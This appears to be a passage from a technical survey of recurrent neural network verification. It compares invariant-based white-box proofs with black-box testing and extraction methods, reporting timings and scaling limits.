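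Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. Checks on a network with one layer of 32 units were much harder, and two of the four reached the 10,000-second limit. On a simulated moon landing, checking a network with two layers of 32 units took less than 0.2 seconds for one step and between 396 and 553 seconds for ten. That was still about three to four times as fast as the previous best method.

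Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) had also used invariants in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* to reduce questions about recurrent networks to simpler ones about networks without recurrence.

The methods differ in what they need and what their answers certify:

| Method | Needs | If it reports a violation | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | verdicts | certain | errors are probably rare among random words |
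| Extraction, then model checking | verdicts; P as a DFA | possibly a false alarm | errors are probably rare, if the DFA passed a random test |
| Property-directed | verdicts; P as a DFA | certain | errors are probably rare among random words |
| Learning the errors | verdicts; any P that can be checked on one word | certain | errors are probably rare among random words |
| White-box | weights; a piecewise-linear system | certain with the exact solver | certain if it finds a proof, but it may find neither |

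Only white-box verification can rule out rare errors, including ones an attacker might look for, but it scales less well than black-box methods. The largest network that Hosseini and colleagues checked had 64 recurrent units, whereas the black-box benchmark allowed up to 600 per layer. A black-box method only has to run the network, so a larger network makes each query slower but doesn't add constraints to solve.

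The experiments don't show which approach is faster on the same problem, because one group of networks classifies words and the other controls machines. Khmelnitsky and colleagues planned to extend property-directed verification to networks that control an environment and compare it with white-box tools on those networks.
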